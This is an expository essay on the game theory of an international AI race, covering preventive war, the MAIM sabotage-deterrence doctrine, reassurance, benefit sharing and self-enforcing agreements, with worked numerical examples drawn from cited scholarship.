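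When a rival's chance of a breakthrough rises over time, the state that already has the technology may delay attacking, because waiting postpones the losses of war. The rival might then succeed earlier than expected. Bas and Coe suggest this is one reason the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, since American leaders expected the Soviet programme to take longer. This explanation fits the model, but American leaders may also have thought the losses from such a war would be too great.

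This gives a state that is developing the technology a reason to hide its progress. A rival that could watch every step would know when success was about to arrive, and λ would then be 1. Openness can reassure a rival when progress is slow but provoke it when progress is fast. Full research transparency between AI powers, which *AI 2040* recommends, would therefore need real limits on progress as well, since revealing an approaching breakthrough could trigger an attack.

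War is also possible before either side has the technology, a case closer to the AI race, where both sides are still trying to build the decisive system. A state may attack if it expects to fall behind, and more readily if it also expects a war once one side succeeds. In Fearon's simpler model of preventive war, the declining state fears only the poor terms it would have to accept in peacetime, not a later attack. A credible promise of a large share would remove that fear, but it would have less effect on a lagging state that also expects the winner to attack it.

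Bas and Coe are more sceptical than Chadefaux about transfers of power. They argue that a transfer made before the breakthrough changes only the starting balance. The expected jump in power remains, so the declining state would soon demand another transfer, and after the breakthrough it would be too weak to demand anything. Their objection assumes that neither side can control the spread of the technology or monitor an agreement well enough to enforce it. If states could verify a limit on the computing power used for training, they would be bargaining over the jump itself and could use Chadefaux's solution. Bas and Coe's assumption would be closer to the truth if a few researchers could produce the breakthrough with a clever algorithm on ordinary hardware.

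### Reassurance without payment

A follower may care more about surviving as an independent state than about a share of the profits. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) proposes that the United States try to show that it would not use AI to threaten its rivals' survival, even if it gained the power to do so. Showing this would raise the loser's payoff, L, without any payment, and so weaken the incentive to strike.

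A promise to leave rivals alone could be easier to keep than a promise to pay them. A leader that doesn't want to dominate others loses nothing by leaving them alone, but it gives up money with every payment. However, rivals cannot see what a leader wants, and what it wants may change under a new government or as it gains power. An aggressive leader would also have good reason to act restrained until its AI was ready.

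Patell and Guest model this with a leader that may be restrained or aggressive. An aggressive leader gains V from dominating its rival but incurs a penalty m if it has promised not to. The promise restrains it only if m is at least V. A damaged reputation is unlikely to be a large enough penalty, because a state that no longer needs partners has little reason to care what they think. Spending money in advance does not work either. An aggressive leader would pay as readily as a restrained one to avoid a preventive war, and money already spent has no effect on the decision to attack.

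A deposit that the leader would forfeit if it broke its commitment is more promising. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely. If it broke its commitment, that jurisdiction could seize or destroy them. The deposit would have to be large enough to matter to a country made far richer by AI and stay in place for as long as the rival was vulnerable. The leader might also use its new military power to take the chips back. Like shared ownership, a deposit works only if the leader would lose more by breaking its promise than it would gain.

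A more ambitious option is to build AI systems that cannot or will not help attack other countries. Rivals would have to verify that these systems had such limits, that no secret systems existed, and that the approved ones would not help build successors without the limits. Patell and Guest regard reliable control over AI behaviour as an unsolved technical problem, so countries cannot offer this guarantee today.

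Restraint looks more practical when the follower is uncertain about the danger. Suppose the follower would lose 1 if the leader destroyed its independence and 0.3 if it fought a preventive war. It attacks only if it thinks the chance of losing its independence is above 30 per cent. If it is certain that the leader will gain overwhelming power, the leader has to convince it that the chance of aggression is below 30 per cent. But suppose the follower thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can provide such power, and a 60 per cent chance that, if it can, the leader will get it first. Even if the leader were certain to use that power aggressively, the danger would be only 30 per cent, and a modest improvement in trust would be enough to prevent an attack. Evidence that AI does confer overwhelming power would raise the perceived danger, and the leader would need to offer much stronger guarantees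 just as it was becoming more able to escape them.

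## The cost and success probability of a sabotage strike

The states in Powell's model fight over the whole stake. A strike on an AI project aims only to delay or destroy the project, without conquering anyone. A follower has to weigh the risks that the strike will fail or provoke retaliation.

### The value of a strike

With q for the probability of success and k for the cost, a strike is worth

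q × (value after success) + (1 − q) × (value after failure) − k.

As in the conditions for a deal, a success raises the follower's chance of winning from p to p′, so it is worth G = (1 − D)(1 − L)(p′ − p) more than a failure. Striking beats racing when

q > k/G.

The cost k is the direct cost of the attack plus the expected damage from retaliation. If the direct cost is 0.02 and there is a 10 per cent chance of retaliation that would cause damage of 0.4, k is 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.06.

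In the earlier example, the follower's chance of winning the race (p) is 0.3, the loser's payoff (L) is 0, and the risk of disaster in a race (D) is 0.2. Suppose that a strike has a cost of 0.06 and a probability of success (q) of 0.5, and that success would raise the follower's chance of winning to 0.6. The follower expects 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 if the strike succeeds and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 if it fails, before subtracting the cost. The average is 0.36, so the strike is worth 0.36 − 0.06 = 0.30, compared with 0.24 for racing without a strike. Success adds 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.24 to the follower's payoff, so striking is better than racing when q is above 0.06/0.24, or 25 per cent.

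Write S for the value of the strike. Joining is worth at least as much as striking when the promised share s satisfies

s ≥ [S/(1 − J) − (1 − h)L]/h,

where h is the probability that the leader delivers. In the example the follower needs 0.30/0.9, or 33 per cent of the prize. A follower that could only race would settle for 27 per cent. The next table changes one feature at a time.

| Change to the example | Value of striking | Smallest acceptable share |
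|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 33% |
| Success probability is 0.8 | 0.37 | 41% |
| Success probability is 0.2 | 0.23 | 27% |
| Chance of retaliation is 20 per cent | 0.26 | 29% |
| Chance of retaliation is 30 per cent | 0.22 | 27% |
| Success raises the chance of winning to 0.9 | 0.42 | 47% |
| Failure lowers the chance of winning to 0.2 | 0.26 | 29% |
| Leader delivers with probability 0.7 | 0.30 | 48% |

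The share never falls below 27 per cent because a follower with a poor strike option can still race. Above that floor, the share rises by 2.7 percentage points for each ten-point increase in the strike's success probability, q, and falls by 1.1 points for each 0.01 increase in its cost.

### Why a delay is worth less than a halt

Few strikes could end a project for good. Suppose the leader's victory would make the follower worse off by the same amount every year afterward. A strike that delays the victory by n years prevents only the first n years of the loss that a permanent halt would prevent. With an annual discount factor of δ, the delay is worth 1 − δⁿ times as much to the follower as the halt.

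| Length of delay | Fraction of a halt's value, δ = 0.9 | Fraction of a halt's value, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% | 3% |
| 1 year | 10% | 5% |
| 3 years | 27% | 14% |
| 5 years | 41% | 23% |
| 10 years | 65% | 40% |

If a permanent halt to the leader's project would be worth 0.5 to the follower, a strike that costs 0.06 and has an even chance of success is worthwhile only if success delays the project by at least 2.6 years at an annual discount factor of 0.9, or by more than five years at 0.95.

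The follower could strike again each time the project recovered. Repeating a strike adds value only if a single strike is worth more than it costs, because each later attack involves the same trade-off between gain and cost. With q at 0.9, a single strike that delays the project by three years is worth 0.06 after its cost, and striking every three years is worth 0.18. A permanent halt at the same odds would be worth 0.39.

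Delay can also let the follower catch up, and even a short delay can matter a great deal for this purpose. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, estimate that China was about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025. For a follower that close, a six-month delay could erase the whole lead, although the postponement alone is worth only a twentieth as much as a halt. A state without a serious project of its own benefits only from the postponement.

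Patell and Guest point out that a rival might expect American dominance to be temporary, which would give it less to gain from an attack. If the rival discounts future losses in the same way, with a discount factor of 0.9, five years of dominance would harm it 41 per cent as much as permanent dominance.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed the doctrine of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state cannot ignore a rival's bid for superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system and would endanger everyone if it loses control. They expect states to sabotage such projects, and the expectation of sabotage to discourage states from starting them.

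MAIM's proponents assume that L is very low, q is high and k is bearable. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the assumption about q by arguing that leading projects depend on large, visible sites and fragile supply chains, and that protecting them would take time and money that a racing state can't spare. MAIM's recommendations are meant to keep sabotage feasible while reducing the risk of escalation. States would discuss their red lines, agree on a ladder of escalating responses, build data centres far from cities, let each other inspect them, and avoid hardening them too much.

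The analogy with nuclear weapons is loose. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, and in Tan's comparison the threshold for a nuclear first strike rises with the damage retaliation would do. MAIM relies instead on the threat of stopping the project itself. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that MAIM needs neither a secure second strike nor proof of who carried out an attack.

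In the example, the threat of a strike could persuade the leader to share without the follower carrying it out. A leader that races undisturbed expects 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the follower strikes, this falls to 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44, or 0.39 if the strike also does damage worth 0.05. A joint project that gives the follower 45 per cent leaves the leader with 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495. This is less than the leader expects from racing undisturbed but more than it expects if the follower strikes, so it shares only if it expects a strike. The threat is credible because striking is worth more to the follower than racing (0.30 against 0.24).

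The option to strike also raises the share the follower can demand. Without it, both sides would accept any follower's share from 27 to 38 per cent. With it, the range is 33 to 57 per cent, which is wider because a deal now also preserves what a strike would have destroyed. If the two sides always settle in the middle, the follower's share rises from 32 to 45 per cent even if no attack takes place. But each side then has a reason to spend money on its bargaining position, the follower on its ability to strike and the leader on protection, and this spending doesn't produce benefits such as cures for diseases.

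Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, three RAND researchers whose critique Hendrycks and Khoja answer, doubt that the threat would deter at all, because a state that halts its programme loses about as much as it would in an attack. Suppose that stopping is worth 0.4 to the leader, racing undisturbed is worth 0.56, and a successful strike merely forces it to stop. Racing is then the better choice whenever the strike's probability of success, q, is below 1. For the threat to work, a successful strike must leave the leader worse off than stopping would, by more than 0.04 if q is 0.8 and by more than 0.16 if q is 0.5.

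Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that races anyway, since that state would have to divert resources to protection and would reveal its intentions. This reply defends MAIM as a way to delay the state rather than deter it. Benefit sharing is a better response because it offers the leader something more attractive than stopping. In the same example with q at 0.5, racing under threat is worth 0.48 to the leader, so it would prefer a joint project worth 0.495 even if the strike does no extra damage.

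### Hardening and dispersal

Most objections to MAIM are claims about one of the parameters. Wildeford and Delaney think that the success probability q could be low and the delay short, since a state can rebuild what it loses, move the work elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. On that view, a follower can have a high q only if it accepts a very high cost k.

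Several RAND researchers want the United States to lower q. Mazarr proposes concealment, dispersal and redundancy, and a formal promise not to attack the other side's AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours a more resilient AI ecosystem. In the worked example, defences that bring q below 25 per cent remove the incentive to strike and return the smallest share the follower will accept to 27 per cent.

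*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if projects come to resist covert sabotage, only the most violent threats are left. The danger depends on how much the follower would gain from a violent attack. Suppose the covert strike has a q of 0.5 and a k of 0.06, as before, and an open attack has a q of 0.9 and a k of 0.20. Compared with racing, the covert strike gains 0.06 and the open attack 0.016, so the follower would choose the covert strike. If better defences cut the covert q to 0.3, its gain falls to 0.012 and the follower switches to open attack. If the open attack's k were 0.25 instead, it would never be better than racing, and still better defences would leave the follower with no reason to attack. So Mazarr's advice is sound if leaders are sufficiently afraid of open war, but otherwise risky.

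Protection also takes time to build, and the follower can see it being built. If the follower expects a strike's success probability q to fall from 0.5 to 0.2 next year, it has to strike now or give up the option. This is the logic of Powell's condition, applied to an expected shift in the power to sabotage. A leader would do better to harden its sites early, before its rivals think the technology is decisive, or to offer a share of the benefits while doing so.

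### Retaliation and escalation

Wildeford and Delaney's other main objection concerns k. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they suspect that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. In the example, where retaliation costs the follower 0.4, striking stops being better than racing once the chance of retaliation passes 25 per cent. If retaliation meant a war that cost the follower five times the value of the prize, a 2 per cent chance would be enough to deter the strike.

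A strike also has a political cost, because attacking another country's data centres is not normal in the way that training AI is. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, since mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. They would keep the cost, k, down by starting with mild measures, which leave time to negotiate, but this helps only if the victim sees those measures as mild.

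Wildeford and Delaney count the difficulty of identifying an attacker as a weakness, because a victim cannot retaliate against an unknown enemy. But this difficulty also makes a follower's threat of sabotage more credible, because a lower chance of retaliation means a lower k.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 per cent that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. Given that, Delaney estimates a 60 per cent chance of Chinese attacks that delay American development by at least six months, and given both, a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down. The product is about 25 per cent, which Delaney describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by six months or more. But that figure is the chance that the attacks cause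 the delay and the United States also backs down. The chance of the delay itself should be at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent.

Burdette and Demelash (2025) are more doubtful in their RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms and think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. One possible reason is that a state that already has AGI could expect a higher q and a lower k than a state without it. If they are right, sharing benefits with the follower to dissuade it from attacking addresses the smaller danger, and a joint project also has to restrain a leader tempted to attack a rival that is catching up.

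Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes a later RAND paper that lists four variables: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of an attack, its cost, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Effectiveness is q and cost is k, and the other two mostly determine G. The paper finds that an attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a durable benefit from being first. Clark concludes from this that explaining powerful AI to governments could make war more likely.

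### Knowing when to strike

A follower also has to know when to strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate how hard it is to follow a rival's progress. If the alarm is false, the follower loses k and gains nothing. Striking on suspicion is therefore better than letting the race run its course only if the follower's confidence that the danger is real exceeds k/(qG), which is 50 per cent in the example.

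It could instead wait for proof, but by then the project may be out of reach. If c is its confidence, waiting is better only while the chance of missing the moment is below

k(1 − c)/[c(qG − k)].

A follower that is 70 per cent sure will wait if that chance is under 43 per cent, but one that is 90 per cent sure will wait only if it is under 11 per cent. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other with near-paranoid intensity, and the formula shows why fast progress would produce such a balance. Better observation helps if it brings proof earlier.

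The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* states that, for MAIM to work, there must be a level of capability that rivals can detect and act on soon enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI. MAIM's favoured red line is an "intelligence recursion", AI research that AI systems carry out entirely by themselves. If a recursion reached superintelligence in days or weeks, the line would be useless. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier line if necessary. But Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden, the larger the lead it can build before its rival can respond, and the more attractive it becomes to break an agreement. Rivals may therefore get much less warning if the most capable systems stay inside the laboratory.

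Wildeford and Delaney add that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. A leader could advance in small steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack. If the gain of 0.24 in the example is divided into ten equal steps, preventing one step is worth 0.5 × 0.024 = 0.012, far less than the strike's cost of 0.06. A strike that stopped all the remaining steps would be worthwhile only while more than five remained, so the follower would have to act in the first half of the project, when the danger is least obvious.

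Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a vague threat can still deter. No rival has tested how much damage to the American power grid would bring a nuclear response. Their argument is reasonable for an act that everyone would recognise as hostile, but less convincing for a training run, which looks much the same whether or not it crosses the line. Mazarr's own answer is that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and through many small steps, so no single moment will justify a war. If he is right, this gradual arrival lowers G as well as blurring the line, and states have little need for MAIM.

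### Formal models of sabotage

Formal models that include sabotage reach different results largely because they make different assumptions about what each side can see. In Root's one-shot game, the United States and China choose without observing each other, and the result is mutual sabotage. In the worked example, the leader moves first and the follower can see what it does. The leader can avoid a strike by sharing, so the same option to strike leads to a deal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) states informally that a regime of threatened sabotage is stable only if each side has enough visibility and enough capability to act.

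Any game with a finite number of players and options has a Nash equilibrium once players may choose at random, so the objection in *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a forum post, that MAIM does not settle into one cannot be literally right. The equilibrium can still be a bad one. Suppose the follower cannot tell whether the leader is secretly racing. If the follower never strikes, the leader races. If it always strikes a racing leader and the leader therefore stops, the strikes become pointless. In equilibrium, the leader races with probability k/(qG), again 50 per cent, and the follower strikes just often enough to make the leader indifferent between racing and not racing, so some strikes hit a leader that was keeping its word.

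In Patell and Guest's standard games, a rival unsure of the leader's intentions decides whether to attack first. Patell and Guest assume in these games that the leader's intentions stay fixed, but they also show that a signal credible under this assumption can fail if intentions may change. Hendrycks and Khoja assert that states cannot trust each other with superintelligence, and Patell and Guest criticise them for not considering whether a leader could cultivate that trust.

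### Would a partner damage its own property?

A follower that has joined the project owns part of what a strike would destroy. Whether this deters it from attacking depends on whether it would lose its share by doing so. In the worked example, with a share of 40 per cent and a leader certain to deliver, membership is worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the follower. A strike that ended its membership would be worth 0.30, so it has no reason to attack. If h, the probability that the leader delivers, falls below 0.83, membership is worth less than the strike. Membership therefore does little to deter a partner that suspects the leader of planning to keep everything.

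A covert strike might leave the membership intact, in which case the partner would lose only the value that the delay took from its share. With a discount factor of 0.9, a three-year delay would reduce the value of a 0.36 share by 27 per cent, or about 0.10. A partner with no other project would gain nothing in return, but one that is secretly building its own AI could accept the loss in exchange for time to catch up.

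Equity and rights to computing power lose value when the project suffers, so they give their owner a reason to protect it. Fixed payments from the leader's treasury may continue after an attack, unless the leader can prove who was responsible and stops paying. A small share does little to deter sabotage in either form. Under the division that Forethought proposed, China would hold less than 1 per cent of the equity if it stayed outside the project, so if a strike halved the project's value, its stake would lose less than half a per cent of the project's original value.

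## Agreements that enforce themselves over time

No court can make a leader deliver the promised share, but if the leader stops delivering, a follower that is still able to race can punish it by resuming. In Powell's model, the declining state loses this ability as its rival grows stronger. A deal might last longer if its terms kept the distance between the two states constant. In *The IAEA Solution*, which also contains the argument about payments described at the start, Stafford and Trager work out when such a deal would hold. The paper is still a preliminary draft, and GovAI's publications list, *International institutions and agreements*, shows no version later than July 2022.

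### A race of random discoveries

In the model, two states accumulate discoveries in basic AI, and the leader starts with more of them. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research has some chance of producing a discovery and some chance of causing an accident that harms both states. Each discovery that is new to both states has a fixed chance of being transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation, so neither state knows in advance how many discoveries it will take. The state that develops it first receives a benefit in every later period, the other suffers a loss in every later period, and neither makes any further decisions.

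Basic discoveries also bring benefits along the way. If only the leader has a discovery, the leader gets the full benefit in every period, and if both states have it, they split the benefit equally. At the end of each period, the leader can pass on some of what it knows. Because the leader has already tested this knowledge, the follower can use it without risking new accidents.

Under the deal, the leader gives the follower one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them never changes. In return, the follower does no research. If the leader withholds a discovery or the follower starts researching, both race from then on. This threat is the grim trigger strategy from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The deal guarantees that the leader will be first, gives the follower a growing stock of knowledge for free, and spares both states the accidents that the follower's research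 would cause. A real agreement could avoid counting discoveries by requiring the leader to hand over all research completed before a certain date.

Once one state races, the other does best to race too, so the threat to respond to a breach by racing is credible in that sense. But both states would still gain from restarting the deal after a breach, and a state that expects to be forgiven has less to lose by cheating.

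### Which gaps allow a deal

In Stafford and Trager's main example, the discount factor is 0.95, research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery, and each new discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative AI. A basic discovery is worth 0.9 per period. Accidents from one state's research do expected damage of 0.25 per period to each side. Transformative AI gives the winner 1 per period and the loser −4. The deal holds if the leader is two discoveries ahead but fails if the lead is one, or three or more.

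The payoffs under these rules show why. The table's unit is the cost of one period's research, and the leader's gain is measured just after the leader makes a discovery, when it must decide whether to pass one on.

| Gap | Follower's chance of winning a race | Follower's gain from the deal | Leader's gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 |
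| 4 | 12% | 7.8 | −1.2 |

At a gap of one, the follower has too good a chance of winning to give up. As the gap grows, its chances fall and the deal becomes more attractive to it. If the leader shares a discovery, it loses half the benefit, 0.45, in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.95, this loss has a present value of 0.45 × 0.95/0.05 = 8.55. The leader is willing to accept that loss to avoid a race it might lose, but at a gap of three the follower's chance of winning is too small to justify it.

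If the loser's cost falls from 4 to 1, the deal fails at every gap. The follower would now accept it even at a gap of one, because losing is less harmful. But losing is also less harmful to the leader, so at a gap of one the leader would be 1.2 worse off sharing the discovery than withholding it, and sharing is even less attractive at larger gaps. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of deal easier, because they give the leader a stronger reason to share.

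The value of basic discoveries matters as well. A follower with no hope of winning might still do research for the sake of ordinary AI. In the example, its research is worth 0.4 × 8.55 = 3.42 per period and costs 1.25, accidents included, so it would keep racing however far behind it was. The outcome is different if basic discoveries are worth less. With everything else in the example unchanged, the same rules give these ranges:

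| Benefit of a discovery per period | Can the states avoid a race? |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Yes, if the gap is large enough, because the follower gives up |
| 0.33 to 0.50 | Yes, if the gap is large enough, because the leader shares, mainly to avoid the follower's accidents |
| 0.50 to 1.03 | Only if the gap is neither too small nor too large |
| Above 1.03 | No |

Stafford and Trager call the outcome in the first two rows the "Hopeless Laggard" effect and the one in the third row the "Goldilocks" effect. They prove the first, but the conditions for the second rest partly on numerical calculations. The Goldilocks effect requires high stakes, middling benefits from basic AI, frequent discoveries, and a low chance that any one discovery is transformative. The last row is discouraging because the more profitable ordinary AI becomes, the harder it is to keep a follower out of the race by sharing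 knowledge. However, deals can survive some secrecy on either side.

### Why payments can fail where knowledge works

If the leader pays the follower to stay out, the follower stops making discoveries while the leader continues, so the gap between them grows. Suppose the follower would give up for good once it was five discoveries behind. When the gap reaches five, the leader can stop paying without starting a race. At a gap of four, the follower knows that the leader's next discovery will end the payments, so it may prefer to race while it still can. The leader expects this and has no reason to pay at a gap of four either. The same reasoning applies at three, two and one, so the deal never starts.

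Whether this happens depends on how quickly the leader makes discoveries. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95 and the leader pays the follower 1 per period until the next discovery. If the leader has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each period, this promise is worth only 2.3 to the follower. If the chance is 1 per cent, it is worth 16.8, close to the 20 that permanent payments would be worth, so the follower may accept payments that it knows will end. Sharing knowledge therefore has the greatest advantage over money when basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

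Access to a model on the leader's own computers has the same weakness as money, because the gap still grows.

Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only monetary payments sustain an agreement, including their low-stakes example. Suppose the leader pays the follower 3.2 per period instead of sharing discoveries. At a gap of one, staying out is worth 23.4 to the follower and racing is worth 21.0. The leader gets 37.3, compared with at most 30.5 from racing. Sharing knowledge would reduce the leader's payoff by about the same amount on average, 3.1 per period, but the leader would have to give up 8.55 at once each time it shared a discovery. The payments are smaller and more frequent, so the leader gains less by skipping one. They do not unravel here because basic AI is valuable enough that the follower would race at any gap, so the leader can never safely stop paying.

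The growing gap can even help, since it makes the follower less likely to return to the race after an unexpected event. But some payment deals only postpone the race. The leader stops paying once it is far enough ahead, and the follower resumes racing with a worse chance of winning than it had at the start.

### Buying out a weapons program

A state can also obtain concessions by threatening to build a weapon, without ever building it. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, models a state that could develop nuclear weapons and a rival that can offer concessions in every period to prevent this. Not building saves the cost of the weapons, and the two states can share that saving. If the rival withdraws the concessions, the other state builds and the saving disappears, so the rival has a reason to keep making them.

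For example, suppose that two states divide benefits worth 1 per period and the discount factor is 0.9. The follower gets 0.2 per period without weapons and 0.5 with them. Building takes one period, and the follower can accept that period's concession while it builds. If the program costs 1.8, a total of 0.3 per period is enough to make the follower hold back. The leader then keeps 0.7 per period, which is better than letting the follower build and getting 0.8 for one period and 0.5 from then on, equivalent to a steady 0.53.

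If the program costs more than 2.7, building isn't worthwhile and the follower gets no concessions. If it costs less than 0.27, the follower would demand more than 0.47, and the leader would rather let it build. A very cheap program can therefore leave the follower worse off. At a cost of 0.27, the follower can get 0.47 per period in concessions, but at 0.18 it gets no offer, builds, and ends up with the equivalent of 0.45. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) draws the same lesson from Spaniel's model, that the cost has to be low enough for the threat to be believable but high enough for the state to want to avoid it.

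The follower also gets nothing if the leader can credibly threaten preventive war. In the example, the follower would not build if an attack on the half-finished program were worth more than 0.53 per period to the leader. This assumes that the leader can detect the program in time.

Unlike a nuclear weapons program, an AI program earns money before it produces anything decisive. If those earnings cover most of the cost of racing, a follower saves very little by staying out, so there is less to bargain over. The gains from a deal would then have to come from reducing the danger of the race itself. This agrees with Stafford and Trager's finding that highly profitable basic AI rules out sharing.

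The follower must also expect to keep the ability to build. According to Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), the summary of a talk by Spaniel, a state may develop weapons despite an acceptable offer if it expects to lose the ability to develop them later. Export controls that threaten to cut a follower off from advanced chips could similarly give it a reason to race now, before its threat to build loses all value, even though they would lower its chance of winning in the long run.

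### Patience helps enforcement and hardens bargaining

Threats of later punishment work best on states that care about the future, but those states also have more reason to hold out for better terms. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models both problems together. Two states first bargain over two possible deals. Each prefers a different deal and can hold out until the other gives in. They then have to enforce the chosen deal with a grim trigger.

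Let s be what a state gets per year under the deal, a what it gets per year while it cheats undetected, and c what it loses per year without cooperation. Payoffs lose value at a discount rate of r per year, and the other side needs a time Δ to detect and answer a violation. A state keeps the deal if

rΔ ≤ ln((a + c)/(a − s)).

Suppose cooperation yields 1 per year, and the states disagree over whether the follower should get 0.5 or 0.1. Cheating yields 2 per year, and each state loses 0.1 per year without a deal. The formula gives the longest detection time at which each deal survives. The last column is the average delay before agreement if neither side gives in immediately.

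| Discount rate | Longest detection time, follower gets 0.5 | Longest detection time, follower gets 0.1 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 years | 2.0 years | 10 years |
| 10% | 3.4 years | 1.0 year | 5 years |
| 20% | 1.7 years | 0.5 years | 2.5 years |

Halving the discount rate doubles the detection time that a deal can tolerate, but it also doubles the delay before the states agree. Patient states hold out longer for a better share because that share is worth more to them over time and they lose less by waiting. In the table, a lopsided deal also needs much faster detection, since a follower with a small share has less to lose by cheating.

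The delays are less certain than the enforcement condition. The model also has equilibria in which one side is likely to give in at once, and Fearon notes that bargaining theory gives no clear prediction when states can propose compromises. Delays are shorter when cooperation matters more. If each state loses 5 per year without a deal, the average delay at a discount rate of 10 per cent falls from five years to about five months.

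Delay is especially harmful in an AI race because the race continues while the states negotiate. Two patient governments that could easily enforce an agreement might still be arguing over shares when one of them wins. A deadline helps because states have less to gain by holding out for a better deal if it will last only a short time. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the decisive concessions in 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate expired.

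Fearon also warns against concluding from past negotiations that cheating is a minor problem. States rarely negotiate seriously over deals they don't expect to be able to enforce, so the talks that do take place tend to get stuck on who gets what. If the United States and China never seriously discussed how to divide the benefits of AI, one explanation would be that neither believed the other would keep its word.

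### How the threat loses its force

Keeping the gap constant may not be enough to preserve the threat. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies two countries that pause their most advanced AI development while the computing power available to them keeps growing. If one secretly resumes, the other can restart its own program, but only if it finds out in time. In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. The threat to restart is credible because racing (1.0) is better than waiting (0.6). It deters cheating if the chance of timely discovery is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent.

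However, growing computing power reduces the time available. A follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had just paused, because it learns less from the leader as it gets closer. After a year's pause, the follower would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, even though the capability gap has not changed. Detecting a violation in time therefore requires more and more monitoring. In the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, which makes restraint more valuable, the agreement can last for about 25 months. Gan's payoffs are illustrative, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact timings.

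Ideally, the threat would also last forever, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where two firms can keep developing AI indefinitely and neither ever wins outright. When racing is a credible punishment, the firms can restrain themselves permanently if and only if each values permanent restraint at least as much as permanent racing. In this model, more patient firms have more reason to hold back because the greatest dangers of a race come later.

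If winning ends the game, the follower can no longer threaten to resume racing once the leader has won, which is when the leader owes it the most. Stafford and Trager's deal avoids this problem because it does not share the prize. When the leader reaches transformative AI, it passes nothing on, and the follower suffers the full loss. In the main example, the discoveries that the follower receives under the deal add 35 to its payoff on average, while accidents subtract 2.8 and the leader's eventual victory subtracts 34.5, so the follower would be better off if all AI research stopped. It accepts the deal at a gap of two only because racing would be worse.

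In a game with a known last round, neither side has a reason to cooperate in that round. The threat to stop cooperating therefore has no force in the round before, and cooperation can unravel back to the start. Fearon attaches little importance to this effect because it can vanish if the states are unsure when the last round will be. This is a good reply for cooperation during the race, and Stafford and Trager rely on the same uncertainty. But it doesn't help with a payment due after the race, since by then the winner knows it has won.

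The leader could instead pay the follower's share in instalments before anyone wins. As in the conditions for a deal, the follower has a 30 per cent chance of winning, the risk of disaster is 20 per cent in a race and 10 per cent in a joint project, and the loser gets nothing. The race ends in a given year with probability u, and the leader makes a payment at the end of each year in which it has not ended. If the race ends, the follower expects 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 of the prize from having raced, so it stays out if the yearly payment is at least 0.24u/(1 − u). The leader expects 0.9 of the prize if the follower stays out and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 if it races, a difference of 0.34. With a discount factor of 0.9, the leader keeps paying only if the payment is at most 0.9 × 0.34u = 0.306u.

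If the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year, yearly payments of between 2.7 and 3.1 per cent of the prize satisfy both sides, even though the follower gets nothing after the leader wins. If that chance rises above about 22 per cent, no yearly payment satisfies both, because the follower needs more compensation than the leader will accept for the risk that the race will end before it is paid. Monthly payments would work for longer as the risk rises, because the race is less likely to end between them.

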